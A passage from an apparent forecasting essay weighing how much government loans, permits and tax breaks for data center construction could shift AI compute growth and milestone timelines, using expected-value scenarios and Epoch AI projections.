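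Even a 1 percent chance that help prevents the stall would have an expected value of about 16 days, more than the 11 days from all the help in the middle case. At a 5 percent chance, the expected value would be nearly three months. An average of likely projects leaves this out, because most of the benefit would come in an unlikely emergency.

There are good reasons to expect compute to grow more slowly. According to Epoch AI, once the leading developers use most of the world's compute, growing it fourfold a year would require companies to more than double capital spending annually. Spending could be about $1 trillion in 2027, so Epoch AI thinks this would be feasible only if AI greatly accelerated economic growth. It still expects progress to continue, because chips will keep improving and even flat spending would add to the stock of compute for years.

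Help on the present scale could not hold off this kind of slowdown for long. The federal loan office's $250 billion would cover about three months of spending at $1 trillion a year, and permits would not increase the supply of memory chips. Help is more likely to have a large effect if a specific obstacle stops construction while customers still want compute and factories can still supply chips. That obstacle could be a financial panic, a wave of local bans, or a failure to connect finished sites to the grid. Governments could respond to any of these and save the years of growth that companies would otherwise lose.

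Even then, the comparison should account for what companies would have done without government help. Builders have already turned to gas turbines, older buildings and other countries to get around shortages. If those workarounds would have kept compute growing 1.5-fold a year, government help prevented a much milder slowdown than the stall in this example.

### If the leading developers would have had the chips anyway

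The same shortages support the case for a negligible effect. If chip factories are sold out until 2028, government help with land, power or taxes mostly affects where the chips go. The leading developers can pay more than almost anyone else, so they would get most of the chips they want with or without help. The extra capacity would therefore go mainly to smaller cloud companies and their customers, who contribute less to the most advanced models.

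This argument is stronger for anyone who expects rapid progress. Portsmouth's first phase and most of the new power plants open in 2028 or later, and regulators are still deciding on the new grid rules, so these projects and rules can't affect an Automated Coder that arrives in 2027. If that system greatly sped up software research, further progress might depend less on the number of data centers, though the AI Futures Project expects compute for experiments to remain a bottleneck.

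Governments could also offset some of their own help, since tariffs make equipment more expensive and subsidies can lead residents to oppose the next project. The low case of one day roughly corresponds to nearly every assisted site opening on time without help and other builders using nearly all of the chips. Forecasters who expect the main milestones before 2029 can reasonably leave government help out of their models. For those who expect them in the mid-2030s, the chance that governments would rescue a stalled buildout matters more than all the tax breaks and permits granted so far.
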